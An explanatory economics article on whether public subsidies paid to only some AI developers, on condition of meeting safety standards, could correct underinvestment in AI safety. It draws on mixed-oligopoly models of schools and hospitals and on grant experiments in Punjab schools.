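# Conditional public subsidies to some AI developers as a remedy for underinvestment in safety

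## The proposal and the economic terms it uses

A conditional subsidy is public support that a recipient gets only if it meets a stated requirement. In proposals to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer, a developer would receive a grant, a tax credit or cheaper computing power in return for reducing the likelihood or severity of harm from its AI systems. The subsidy is selective if a government offers it to some competing developers but not others.

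The case for paying AI developers rests on a mismatch between who gains from an AI system and who suffers when it fails. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies keep the rewards of powerful systems while society carries the gravest risks, including malicious use and loss of human control. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) call the same mismatch a market failure in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW. Both works recommend rewards for safety. The proposal for selective subsidies adds the claim that a government need not pay every developer, because paying one or a few can improve the conduct of the rest.

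That claim comes from research on public services. Ghandour and Straume (2022), in *Optimal funding coverage in a mixed oligopoly with quality competition*, modelled health care and schooling, where funding one of two private providers can be enough to restore good quality. The reasoning may not transfer to AI developers. One reason is that Ghandour and Straume assume nobody can verify quality well enough to write it into a contract, whereas a payment conditional on safety requires safety to be verifiable in this way.

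### Three developers and one payment

Suppose that three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell competing AI models. Each company's safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time it puts into reducing the chance or size of harm from its models. For simplicity, assume that safety investment comes in teams of researchers that each cost 10 million dollars a year. The government offers Alder 10 million dollars a year if its models meet a safety standard. The standard requires that independent testers, after weeks of trying, fail to get usable instructions for a biological weapon from the models. Meeting it takes three teams. Birch and Cedar would get nothing even if their models passed the same test. What happens to the safety of all three companies' models?

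The question covers all three developers because any of them can cause harm. A payment that made Alder's models safer but pushed Birch and Cedar to rush theirs could leave the public in more danger.

The invented figures below show how much harm each additional team at Alder would prevent in a year. Alder itself would otherwise have borne a quarter of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation.

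| Team | Harm prevented, all of society (million dollars) | Part that would have fallen on Alder | Cost of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 15 | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Third | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Fourth | 8 | 2 | 10 |

### Externality, underinvestment and first-best

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and that the firm does not take into account. Pollution is the traditional example. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that a polluter weighs its own costs and profits but not the neighbours' medical bills or the tourist trade lost to the smoke. A company's research creates a beneficial externality when it adds to general knowledge and other companies build on it without paying.

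Safety investment involves both kinds. If a criminal uses Alder's model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer third-party harm, since they are neither Alder's staff nor its customers. If Alder instead publishes a technique that makes models safer, Birch and Cedar can copy it for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, gives the example of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo let other carmakers copy for free in 1959. A race adds another variety, which Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls a "hazard externality". It arises when a company gains from reaching an advanced system sooner but bears only part of the risk that its speed adds.

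Underinvestment means spending so little on safety that one more unit would be worth more to society than it costs. With the figures above, Alder hires the first team because it costs 10 million dollars and saves Alder 15 million. Alder doesn't hire the second team, which would cost the same but save it only 7.5 million. The second and third teams would be worth 30 million and 16 million to society, more than they cost, so Alder underinvests by two teams.

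In general, let *b(s)* be the value to society of one more unit of safety when a developer already has *s* units, *c* the cost of that unit, and *k* the share of that value the developer receives. The developer stops where *k* × *b(s)* = *c*. The best stopping point for society is where *b(s)* = *c*. If *k* is below one and each further unit is worth less than the last, the developer stops too early, and a smaller *k* makes it stop earlier still. A low safety budget does not by itself prove underinvestment, though. Alder's fourth team would cost 10 million dollars and prevent 8 million dollars of harm, so society is better off without it even though some danger remains.

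The first-best is the outcome that a planner who knew everything and cared about everyone's welfare would choose. If Birch and Cedar face the same figures as Alder, and no company's choice affects the others, the first-best is three teams at each company, or nine in all, compared with three in all without a subsidy. Paying Alder alone brings the total to five, so one subsidy is enough only if it leads its rivals, Birch and Cedar, to add the other four teams without being paid.

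Economic models of AI competition often use a narrower benchmark than the first-best, so comparing their conclusions requires checking which benchmark each one uses. Gan's benchmark is the pace of development that would maximise the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the developers' own stakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier of a language model and the competing businesses that build on it. Its main welfare measure does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. A level of safety that is optimal by either benchmark could still be well short of the first-best.

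### Equilibrium and the responses of rivals

Alder's best choice usually depends on what Birch and Cedar do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Social interactions and economic outcomes* introduces the subject with the simple example of driving. When everyone else keeps to the right, each driver wants to keep to the right too. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Flatmates may all want a clean kitchen, but each would rather someone else cleaned it, so the dishes pile up.

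When Alder receives a subsidy, it changes its safety investment. Birch and Cedar adjust theirs in response, Alder adjusts again, and this continues until no company wants to change its investment, which is the new equilibrium. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) solves its model of an AI race in much the same way. Its program starts with a guess at each developer's spending, replaces each guess with the best response to the others, and repeats this until the guesses stop changing. The effect of a subsidy is the change from the old equilibrium to the new one. This may be very different from the immediate effect on the company that receives the money.

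Safety choices are strategic complements if more safety by one firm leads its rivals to do more, and strategic substitutes if it leads them to do less. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer drew this distinction for prices and quantities in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983). Their test is whether a more aggressive move by one firm raises or lowers what a competitor would earn by being slightly more aggressive itself. When a bakery cuts its prices, the bakery across the street often does best to cut its own, so their prices are complements. When one oil producer pumps more and the price of oil falls, another may find it worthwhile to pump less, in which case their quantities are substitutes.

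If Alder invests more in AI safety, Birch could plausibly respond by investing either more or less. Once Alder's models have passed the government's test, business customers may start asking Birch for the same assurance, which would give Birch a reason to invest. Alternatively, Birch may use Alder's published methods and cut its own safety staff, or it may treat Alder's greater caution as a chance to get ahead. The response may also depend on the state of the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended partly on the opponent's last move and partly on who was ahead.

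In the invented market, the subsidy's overall effect depends on how Alder's rivals respond. Alder's two extra teams prevent 46 million dollars of harm a year. If Birch moved its only safety team to product development, 60 million dollars of harm would return, so the subsidy would increase total harm. If Birch and Cedar each hired a second team to keep up, they would prevent another 60 million dollars of harm at no cost to the government.

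### Four kinds of support

Public support for developers differs in who may receive it and in what the recipient must do. The two distinctions give four kinds.

| | Unconditional | Conditional on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | Alder alone gets 10 million dollars, whatever it does | Alder alone gets 10 million dollars, if its models meet the standard |
| Universal | All three companies get 10 million dollars, whatever they do | Each company gets 10 million dollars if its models meet the standard |

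A universal conditional scheme may pay only one company because the others fail the test. It differs from a selective scheme because Birch could get the money by improving its models, which gives it a direct reason to try. Under a selective scheme, only competitive pressure would lead Birch to improve.

Conditions matter because money alone may not change a developer's calculation. If Alder receives 10 million dollars unconditionally, a second team still costs it 10 million and saves it only 7.5 million, so it keeps the money and still funds just one team. If the subsidy requires three teams, they cost Alder 30 million and save it 26.5 million. With the 10 million subsidy, Alder comes out 6.5 million ahead, compared with 5 million if it funds one team and forgoes the subsidy, so it accepts. Any payment above 8.5 million would have been enough.

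Unconditional support can also lower the price of something that developers need. This kind of support does affect their choices, though not necessarily in favour of safety. Jensen and colleagues study a discount on computing power for a single developer, which is free to use the cheaper computing power for safety or for performance. They also examine an unconditional price change that applies to every developer. Rehse and colleagues point to similar support in the European Union, whose "AI Factories" can widen access to computing power, data and talent but have no particular focus on safety.

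The most concrete American example of universal conditional support is a tax credit that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in 2025. Axios (2025) reported that March that the group was about to press Republicans to include it in their budget reconciliation package. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes that a developer could claim 25 per cent of its qualifying spending on security research and responsible development. The developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings, subject to security redactions, and maintain a public policy on managing its models' risks. The group describes the credit as voluntary and aimed at developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, without singling out any company. For Alder, a credit at that rate would cut the cost of a team to 7.5 million dollars. A second team would save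 Alder exactly that much, so Alder would be indifferent about hiring one and still unwilling to hire a third.

Some schemes do not fit neatly into one cell of the table. Rehse and colleagues propose a series of prizes for reaching safety milestones. Any qualified institution could compete, but only the first to reach each milestone would be paid. They leave open whether to limit entry to institutions based in the European Union, a restriction that would make the scheme selective from the start.

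Selective conditional support for AI developers is the least detailed of the four. Jensen and colleagues describe contracts under which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for a discount on computing power, but leave them for future research. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of their paper, gives the example of a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, and suggests that such conditional support is probably much better than changing prices alone.

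### The argument in five premises

The case for paying some developers on condition that their systems are safer needs all of the following premises.

1. Competing developers spend too little on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, describe a firm that divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. The premise is that firms in this position choose less safety than is best for society.

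2. Paying some of them lowers total risk once rivals have responded. Total risk includes harm from the systems of developers that receive nothing. The premise can hold even if safety choices are substitutes, provided that the rivals' cuts do not outweigh what the subsidy adds.

3. Conditions turn the money into safety and not into speed. The same chips and engineers can serve either purpose. There is also the matter of additionality, the share of subsidised safety work that would not have happened without the subsidy. Alder would have hired one of its three teams anyway, so its additionality is two thirds.

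4. Safety can be verified well enough to pay for. A feature of an AI system is verifiable if a payment can depend on its measurement and an outsider can settle a dispute about the result. An inspector can count Alder's teams without much trouble. It is harder to establish that a model will not cause a rare disaster. Arbel, who favours subsidies for safety research, regards the difficulty of telling such research apart from general capability work as the most serious objection to them.

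5. No other instrument does the job better. Governments could tax developers for the harm they impose, as the economist Arthur Pigou suggested for polluters in 1920, or make them liable for damage, or bind all of them to a common rule. Voluntary agreements are another possibility: in September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Gan notes, commits them to safety controls and audits but carries no penalties. Subsidies need public funds, and audits and fines, in Tsoy's comparison, do not.

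The premises do not all apply to the same policies. If rivals respond badly to a payment they cannot receive, a government could still offer it to every developer. But that would not help if nobody can verify safety, because a subsidy for every developer would depend on the same safety test.

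## Why funding one private provider can be enough in health care and schooling

A profit-seeking firm can choose the wrong quality even when its customers see exactly what they are buying. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributed this to information that prices don't convey. A firm learns from departures how much quality matters to customers who are close to leaving, but not how much it matters to inframarginal customers, who would buy anyway.

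Suppose a private clinic has 100 patients, charges them all the same fee, and could hire another nurse for $10,000 a year. The average patient values the extra nurse at $150, so the nurse would be worth $15,000 to the patients together. But the patient closest to leaving values the nurse at $50, so the clinic can raise its fee by only $50 without losing anyone. That would bring in $5,000, so the clinic doesn't hire. The clinic can also spend too much. If the patient closest to leaving valued the nurse at $200 and the average patient at $80, the clinic would spend $10,000 on something worth $8,000 to its patients.

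Ellison derives the general rule in *Monopoly*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT economics course. A monopolist adds quality until the extra cost per customer equals the benefit to the marginal customer, who is just willing to buy. A planner would instead use the average benefit to all customers served. If customers are all alike, these benefits are equal and the monopolist chooses the right quality. Otherwise, a regulator who wants to correct the monopolist has to know how much customers value quality on average, which Spence described as a difficult question of information.

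Ghandour and Straume set this problem aside by assuming that all users value quality equally. Quality is still too low in their model, because private providers hold it down to reduce price competition.

### One public and two private schools

The model fits services that both public and private providers supply. In 2018, across the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, about 82 per cent of 15-year-olds attended public schools, 13 per cent attended private schools that depended on government money, and 5 per cent attended independent private ones. In Chile, more than half attended government-funded private schools. Ghandour and Straume asked which private providers a government should fund in such a market.

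Their market has one public and two private providers. To keep them apart, call the public one City School and the private ones Harbour and Meadow. The three stand at equal distances around a circle of length one, and families live evenly along it. Every family picks one school. A family at distance *x* from a school gets this much from choosing it:

*v* + *βq* − *r* − *tx*

Here *v* is the basic value of schooling, *q* is the school's quality, *β* is what a family would pay for one more unit of quality, *r* is the fee the family pays, and *t* is the cost of travelling one unit of distance. Distance can also stand for how poorly a school suits a child, for example in its teaching style.

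A school of quality *q* with a share *D* of the pupils has costs of *cD* + *kq*²/2. The first term is the cost of teaching, *c* per pupil. The second is the cost of quality, which rises faster the better the school already is. It does not depend on how many pupils attend, since a new laboratory, for example, costs the same whether 200 or 300 children use it.

Decisions come in three stages.

1. The regulator chooses which schools to fund, the price *p* that a funded school receives per pupil, and the share *s* of that price that families pay themselves, known as the copayment rate.
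2. All three schools choose their quality at the same time.
3. Private schools outside the scheme set their own fees, and families choose a school.

Harbour and Meadow maximise profit. City School and the regulator maximise social welfare, meaning what families gain plus what schools earn, minus public spending.

In this model, families can see which school is better, but quality is not verifiable, so no contract can require a school to reach a given level. Instead, a school that takes public money must accept a regulated price, and it remains free to choose its quality. Its only reason to choose good quality is that better schools attract more pupils, and each pupil brings in the regulated price.

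### How private schools hold quality down

As an example, let *β* = 3, *t* = 3, *k* = 5 and *c* = 1. (Ghandour and Straume's solution holds only if *k* is at least 3*β*²/(2*t*), which is 4.5 for these values.) Suppose there are a million pupils and money is measured in thousands of dollars a year, so teaching a pupil costs 1,000 dollars a year.

Quality is at its first-best level when the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. At each school, that unit is worth *β* to each pupil, or *βD* altogether, and costs *kq*. With pupils divided equally, *D* is one third, so the first-best quality is *q* = *β*/(3*k*) = 0.2.

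Now suppose the regulator funds only City School, so Harbour and Meadow depend on the fees they set. If all three schools offered quality of 0.2 and charged 2,000 dollars, would Harbour gain by lowering its quality to 0.19?

Harbour would save 9.75 million dollars by lowering its quality. It would also have to cut its fee by about 14 dollars, because families will pay less for a worse school. Meadow, facing a weaker competitor, would then raise its own fee by about 4 dollars, and some families put off by the higher fee would choose Harbour. Once the fees settled, Harbour's fee income net of teaching costs would be 9.27 million dollars lower, leaving Harbour about half a million dollars better off overall.

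The cut is profitable only because Meadow changes its fee. If Meadow had kept its fee at 2,000 dollars, Harbour would have lost 9.93 million dollars of net income, more than the saving, and would have stayed at 0.2. The same kind of reaction discourages improvement. When a private school raises its quality, its unfunded rival cuts its fee and wins back some of the pupils that the better quality had attracted. Ghandour and Straume call this the negative competition externality.

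Its size follows from the demand equation. A school's share of pupils is

*D* = 1/3 + [*β*(2*q* − *q*′ − *q*″) − (2*r* − *r*′ − *r*″)] / 2*t*

where *q*′ and *q*″ are the qualities of the other two schools, and *r*′ and *r*″ are their fees. When Harbour has a third of the pupils, an extra unit of quality is worth *βD* = 1 to it, because it could raise its fee by the full value of the improvement without losing anyone. That is also exactly what the improvement is worth to its pupils. If nothing else happened, Harbour would set 1 = 5*q* and choose the first-best.

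But an extra unit of quality at Harbour makes Meadow cut its fee by 2*β*/15, or 0.4. Harbour loses 1/(2*t*), or one sixth, of the market for each unit Meadow cuts, and it earns a margin of 1 on every pupil, so its lost profit is 0.4 × 1/6 × 1, about 0.067. Harbour therefore sets 1 − 0.067 = 5*q* and chooses a quality of 0.187, as does Meadow. Ghandour and Straume's expression for this case, 14*β*/(45*k*), gives the same figure.

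Each private school thus offers 14/15 of the first-best quality, whatever the values of *β*, *t*, *k* and *c*, provided that each school has a third of the pupils. City School partly makes up for the shortfall by choosing a quality of 0.209, but average quality is still only 0.194.

The regulator cannot fully repair this by changing what families pay at City School, because no fee there gets both quality and travel right. A higher fee sends pupils to Harbour and Meadow, which gives those schools more reason to invest. In the example, raising the fee from about 2,067 to 2,167 dollars would bring quality at both private schools up to 0.2. However, quality at City School would drop to 0.184, the school would keep only 29 per cent of the pupils, and some families would travel past their nearest school.

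Harbour can influence Meadow's fee only because schools set their quality before their fees. Ghandour and Straume credit Ma and Burgess's *Quality competition, welfare, and regulation* (1993) with showing that this sequence causes the shortfall. The sequence is plausible for schools and hospitals, which can change a fee much faster than they can build a laboratory or train staff.

### Bringing one private school into the scheme

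Suppose the regulator now funds Harbour too. The regulator then sets Harbour's price, so Meadow cannot influence it and no longer has a reason to hold quality down. With a third of the pupils, Meadow sets 1 = 5*q* and chooses a quality of 0.2, even though it receives no public money and is under no obligation to anyone. For any given number of pupils, Meadow has the right incentive to provide quality, whatever the regulated price and copayment rate.

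Harbour's position is less comfortable. Meadow can still change its fee, and it cuts it by *β*/4, or 0.75, for every extra unit of quality at Harbour. That takes back one eighth of the pupils whom Harbour's improvement would otherwise attract. Harbour's best choice is

*q* = 7*β*(*p* − *c*) / (8*kt*)

which is 0.175 × (*p* − 1) here. If the regulator simply paid Harbour the old market fee of 2,000 dollars, Harbour would choose 0.175, which is worse than the 0.187 it offered before it joined. To get 0.2, the regulator has to pay about 2.14, or 2,143 dollars per pupil. Ghandour and Straume's formula for the right price, *c* + 8*t*/21, gives the same amount.

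All three schools now offer the same quality, so the copayment rate should be set so that each family chooses the nearest one. Families will do this only if all three schools cost them the same. Meadow charges 2,000 dollars, so families at the funded schools should pay 2,000 of the 2,143 dollars, or about 93 per cent, which agrees with the published expression (21*c* + 7*t*)/(21*c* + 8*t*).

| | City School | Harbour | Meadow |
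|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, only City School funded | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Fee to families | $2,067 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Quality, City School and Harbour funded | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fee to families | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Income per pupil | $2,143 | $2,143 | $2,000 |

One price and one copayment rate are enough because the regulator has to correct only two things, Harbour's quality and how families sort themselves among schools. Meadow's quality needs no separate correction, and City School already does what is best for society.

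In this example, social welfare rises by only about 1.1 million dollars a year, while the government pays Harbour about 48 million. Ghandour and Straume count such a payment as a transfer, which leaves society neither richer nor poorer, but in practice taxes discourage some work and investment. If raising a dollar of tax cost society more than about two cents on top of the dollar, the scheme would do more harm than good. The scheme also raises Harbour's annual profit from 246 to 281 million dollars, while profit at the other private school, Meadow, falls to 233 million because Meadow now spends more on quality and charges the same fee.

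In this example, quality recovers because the price is fixed, not because the government pays. Ghandour (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Quality Competition in Regulated Markets*, solves the same market with both private providers in the scheme. With the numbers used here, the thesis's formulas give quality of 0.2 at all three schools when the regulated price is 2,000 dollars, even if families pay the whole price. Funding Harbour alone does only as well as regulating every school, and in this example it needs public money that a price rule for all of them would not.

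### Conditions for the result

Funding one private provider is enough only in a market of three or four providers, and the number that need funding grows with the market. Ghandour and Straume sketch how the argument extends to more than three providers. No two unfunded private providers may be neighbours on the circle, since they would again soften price competition with each other. Every funded private provider must also face the same number of unfunded neighbours, or one regulated price will not suit them all. With one public and five private providers, the government would have to fund two of the five, the second and fourth around the circle from the public one.

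Funding more providers can make the outcome worse. In a market of four private providers, funding two that are opposite each other achieves the first-best outcome, even though there is no public provider. Funding three does not, because one of the three has no unfunded neighbour and responds differently to the common price.

The high copayment rate is a harder condition to meet. Governments usually keep fees for public services low so that everybody can afford them, and many charge nothing for schooling. If the regulator in the example held families' share at 80 per cent instead of 93, the best regulated price under Ghandour and Straume's formula would be about 2,306 dollars, and quality would be 0.229 in Harbour, 0.201 in City School and 0.171 in Meadow. Meadow would have to compete with two subsidised schools, lose pupils, and cut its quality to below what it offered when Harbour was outside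 the scheme. Whenever the copayment rate is below its ideal level and the regulator sets the best price for that rate, the funded private provider has the highest quality of the three and the unfunded private one the lowest.

A government may not be free to choose the price either. Ghandour's thesis analyses how many private providers to fund when the price and the copayment rate are both fixed, perhaps because of a budget or a promise to voters. In a numerical example with two private providers, it is best to fund both if the price is low, one if it is in a middle range, and neither if it is high. A funded private provider's quality rises with the price, so a high price can lead to quality that costs more than it is worth to users. In the school example, a regulated price of 3,000 dollars would push Harbour's quality to 0.35, far above the first-best level.

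Several simplifications also favour the scheme.

Every child attends one of the three schools whatever the fees are, so the only harm from a fee of twice the teaching cost is that it moves money from families to schools. In a market where people can go without the service, high fees would lead some of them to do so, and the regulator would need to correct that too.

Ghandour and Straume mention that hospitals paid a fixed price for each type of diagnosis could record a patient under a more expensive one. Providers in their model can't game the rules this way, because there is only one service and one price.

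The public provider maximises social welfare, so City School raises its quality when the private schools fall short and returns it to 0.2 when they recover. A public school that cared mainly about its budget, staff or enrolment might not do either.

Finally, the regulator keeps the price it promised. Harbour invests before it is paid because it expects to receive the regulated price of 2,143 dollars per pupil. If it suspected that the government would later cut the price to 2,000 dollars, it would choose a quality of 0.175 from the start.

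Many private schools and hospitals are non-profit, but the assumption that private providers maximise profit may still be a reasonable one for them. Ghandour and Straume cite evidence that non-profit providers often respond to financial incentives much as for-profit ones do. Field evidence is needed to show whether actual schools respond to a funded rival as Meadow does.

### Users who differ, and quality they cannot see

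Other models of mixed public and private markets reach less clear-cut conclusions, mostly because they assume that users differ or that users cannot fully observe quality.

*Quality and competition between public and private firms* (Laine and Ma, 2017) reintroduced Spence's problem. In its model, a public firm competes with an unsubsidised private firm, and some consumers care about quality more than others. The public firm maximises social welfare, so it sets its price such that the two firms' prices differ by as much as their costs do. Consumers then sort efficiently between the better product and the cheaper one.

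The private firm still takes the public firm's price into account when it chooses its quality. When it sells the better product, it picks the quality that would be ideal for someone who values quality more than its marginal customer does. For some populations, that person's valuation equals the average among the firm's customers, so the firm picks the quality a planner would want. In one example, consumers' valuations of quality are spread evenly between 10 and 11, and each unit of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to produce. The firms choose qualities of 10.25 and 10.75, which are the ideal levels for the half of consumers who value quality less and the half who value it more, respectively.

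However, an even spread is a special case. Where the private firm sells the better product, Laine and Ma's condition for efficiency depends on the share of consumers above a given valuation, divided by the density of consumers at that valuation. Efficiency is assured if this ratio changes linearly with the valuation, which is unlikely in a population picked at random. When quality is not efficient, both firms offer too much or both offer too little. So a single public competitor can correct a private firm without any grants, but only in favourable circumstances. Laine and Ma add that a public firm facing two private ones has too few instruments, since its one price cannot sort consumers efficiently among three firms. Ghandour and Straume's regulator overcomes a similar shortage by bringing a private provider into the scheme, so that the price paid to providers and the fee paid by users can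 serve separate purposes.

Balmaceda (2025), in *Competition Between Private and Public Providers with Vouchers*, casts doubt on the step that produces the competition externality. In this model, consumers differ in how much they care about quality and in which provider they prefer, and better quality makes each customer more expensive to serve. When one provider improves, it takes customers from its rivals, which pushes them to cut prices. But it also raises its own price, which gives them room to raise theirs, so some rivals may cut prices and others may not. If a rival responds by charging more, the improving provider gains from the rival's higher price as well as from its own better quality, and it has an incentive to raise quality rather than hold it down. In that case, a regulator who fixed the rival's price would remove a reason to improve.

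Balmaceda concludes that the usual confidence in vouchers (public money that follows each user to the provider they choose) owes a lot to simplified models in which firms are alike and consumers differ in only one way. This does not overturn Ghandour and Straume's result under its own assumptions, but it means that a government would have to know how rivals' prices respond in a particular market before relying on funding just one provider.

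*Competition in Public Service Provision* (Besley and Malcomson, 2017) models a service with one kind of quality that users see before they choose and another that they discover only afterwards. Parents can read a school's curriculum, for example, but can't easily tell in advance whether its teachers are enthusiastic. In the model, a for-profit provider supplies none of the hidden kind, because it costs money and attracts no users. A non-profit provider supplies some because it cares about quality for its own sake.

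Besley and Malcomson then let a for-profit provider enter a market previously served only by a publicly funded non-profit. If the non-profit stays in business, users gain from the entry. They switch only if the newcomer's visible quality is high enough to make up for the missing hidden quality, and those who don't switch are no worse off. But entry happens less often than it would against a for-profit incumbent, because the newcomer needs a larger cost advantage. The government should generally pay the two providers different amounts per user, because the payment to the newcomer also affects how likely it is to enter. Whether the newcomer should receive more or less depends on the market.

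This is an argument for treating providers unequally that does not depend on softened price competition. It also shows how much Ghandour and Straume's remedy depends on what users can see. The regulated price gives Harbour a reason to improve because a better school attracts more pupils, each worth 2,143 dollars in income. An improvement that no family notices attracts no pupils, so a higher price per pupil gives Harbour no reason to make it.

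## What happened when only some schools received grants

Two randomised experiments in Punjab, Pakistan, tested how private schools respond when a competitor receives a grant and they do not. In one, a single private school in a village received cash, and test scores did not rise at that school or at its unfunded rivals. In the other, the government gave money to a village's public schools, and scores rose at those schools and at private schools that received nothing.

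Both experiments took place in villages where almost every child attends a local school, so each village is a separate market. Researchers could give grants in some villages, withhold them in others, and compare all the schools, including those that got no money.

### One private school or all of them

*Upping the Ante* (Andrabi, Das and colleagues, 2020) studied 855 private schools in 266 villages. A typical village had three private and two public schools, and a typical private school had 140 pupils, who each paid about 200 rupees (2 dollars) a month. After a public ballot in 2012, the researchers offered a grant to one randomly chosen private school in each of about 114 villages. In about 75 other villages they offered one to every private school, and in the rest they offered none.

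Each grant was 50,000 rupees, then about 500 dollars, or 15 per cent of a typical school's annual revenue. It could pay two teachers for a year. Owners had to open a temporary bank account and submit a spending plan, but they did not have to follow the plan, and no payment depended on results.

| Change relative to villages without grants | Lone recipient | Its unfunded rivals | Schools in villages where all got grants |
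|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | +22 | 0 | +9 |
| Monthly fee (rupees) | +1 | 0 | +19 |
| Test scores (standard deviations) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| Yearly spending on teachers' pay (rupees) | −9,900 | +800 | +33,000 |
| Closures within two years (percentage points) | −9 | −3 | −2 |

A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to above about 56 per cent of the others.

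Schools that were the only ones in their village to receive a grant bought furniture and computers. They added about nine more desks than schools in villages without grants, enough to seat 18 children, and spent no more on teachers. In villages where every private school received a grant, owners bought furniture but also improved classrooms and raised teachers' pay by about a fifth. Their schools were more likely to have a library or sports facilities, and fees rose by 8 per cent. Scores rose almost as much among children who had attended the same school throughout, so the gain did not come from new arrivals.

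It is fairly clear that universal recipients charged more and paid teachers more than lone recipients did, and somewhat less certain that their pupils learned more. If funding one school and funding all had the same effect on fees, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 2 times in 100. For test scores the figure is 7 in 100, and it rises to between 12 and 19 when Andrabi and colleagues adjust for chance differences between the groups or for the lower closure rate among lone recipients. The gain of nine pupils where all schools had grants could also be due to chance.

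Unfunded rivals did not measurably change their spending, fees or test scores. Evidence for Policy Design's *Schools need money, and how you give it to them matters* (2019), a Harvard policy brief on the experiment, explains that a lone recipient looks for children who would otherwise have dropped out or never enrolled, and avoids taking pupils from its neighbours. However, the researchers did not track where the new pupils came from, and their estimate for the rivals is too imprecise to rule out a loss of ten pupils at each. The grant also kept some schools open, which accounts for some of the 22 extra pupils. When Andrabi and colleagues estimated what enrolment would have been if the closed schools had survived, the lone recipients' advantage fell to about 11 pupils.

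### Why a lone recipient adds desks

A school owner with a grant can add seats and fill them at the existing fee, or improve the school and charge existing pupils more. According to Andrabi and colleagues, the more profitable choice depends on whether competing schools have money too.

Suppose two private schools each have 100 pupils paying 200 rupees a month, and 20 other children in the village would pay that fee if there were room. A grant covers either 20 new seats or better teaching, for which parents would pay another 20 rupees a month per pupil. If only one school has a grant, the new seats would bring in 4,000 rupees a month and better teaching 2,000, so its owner adds the seats.

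If both schools have grants and both buy desks, they have 40 new seats for 20 children, so each has a reason to undercut the other to fill its empty places. If fees fall to 180 rupees and each school ends up with 110 pupils, each takes in 19,800 rupees, less than the 20,000 it started with. An owner who expects the other school to expand therefore does better to invest in teaching and earn the extra 2,000.

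The researchers' formal model has the same structure. Two schools that are short of money choose how many places to offer and what quality to provide, then set fees. If a school would invest in quality when it alone received a grant, at least one school would also do so when both received grants. In some markets, quality improves only if both receive grants.

In the Punjab model, fear that a rival will cut its fees therefore encourages a school to improve quality, the opposite of its effect in Ghandour and Straume's model. A school in the Punjab model, unlike in theirs, can grow by serving children who have no school place, and better quality helps it avoid a fee war because parents no longer see the schools as interchangeable.

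The lone recipients in Punjab got their cash regardless of enrolment and continued to set their own fees, so the experiment does not directly test Ghandour and Straume's scheme.

Villages where every school had a grant also received more money in total, typically three times as much, which might be a simpler explanation for the contrast. The extra money alone could have raised teachers' pay, as several schools tried to hire from the same small pool. Andrabi and colleagues used differences in village size to compare places with similar funding per pupil, and the pattern remained. They could not test the model itself because they had no direct measures of the costs and parental demand it depends on.

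The study compared spending 150,000 rupees on one grant in each of three villages with spending it on three grants in one village. The estimated total gain across all children was 115 standard deviations for the concentrated grants and at most 60 to 70 for the scattered ones. The second figure generously assumes that each child who switched to a recipient school gained as much as a child who moves from a public to a private school.

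School owners gained more when theirs was the only school in the village to receive a grant. Those grants earned an estimated 92 to 114 per cent a year, compared with 10 to 30 per cent where all schools received them. A private lender would therefore tend to finance one school per village, even if financing all of them would benefit the children more. Andrabi and colleagues suggest that a government could encourage wider lending by promising to cover part of the lender's losses. They later worked with a provider of small loans and reported high take-up and few defaults, though this does not show whether loans would lead to the same difference in test scores as the grants did.

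### Grants to public schools

Andrabi, Bau and colleagues (2024), in *Crowding in Private Quality*, evaluated a government programme that funded public schools but not private ones. The study covered 80 villages, each with about three public and three private schools. The government ran the programme in randomly selected villages, and the main payments began in 2006–07. By 2011 the average public school in those villages had received 122,000 rupees (1,740 dollars) more than public schools in the comparison villages, equal to 29 per cent of a typical public school's annual spending. Schools in the comparison villages also received some grants, so the experiment measured the effect of extra funding, much of which arrived early.

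At each public school, a council that included parents worked with a non-profit organisation to decide what the school needed. The council could hire teachers on temporary contracts, which public schools could not otherwise easily do.

In 2011, test scores in the programme villages were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in both public and private schools. The estimates for private schools range from 0.16 to 0.32, depending on which earlier differences between schools the researchers adjust for. Enrolment did not shift noticeably between the two sectors. Private school fees did not rise by a statistically significant amount, so owners may have paid for some of the improvement out of their profits.

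Competition is the most likely reason for the private schools' improvement. A 2021 draft of the study compares private schools by their typical distance from the public schools in the village. Scores rose by 0.28 to 0.36 standard deviations at a distance of 185 metres and hardly rose at 838 metres, although this difference is only marginally significant. Private schools also improved more in villages where the public schools had started out better and were presumably stronger competitors.

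The private schools hired better-qualified teachers. The share with at least a bachelor's degree was 8.6 percentage points higher than in the comparison villages, and the share with teacher training was 6.6 points higher. These teachers probably did not come from the public schools, where pay was several times higher. Andrabi and colleagues also doubt that public-school pupils passed on what they had learned to friends in private schools, since private-school pupils were already about two grades ahead. They conclude that public and private quality were strategic complements in these villages.

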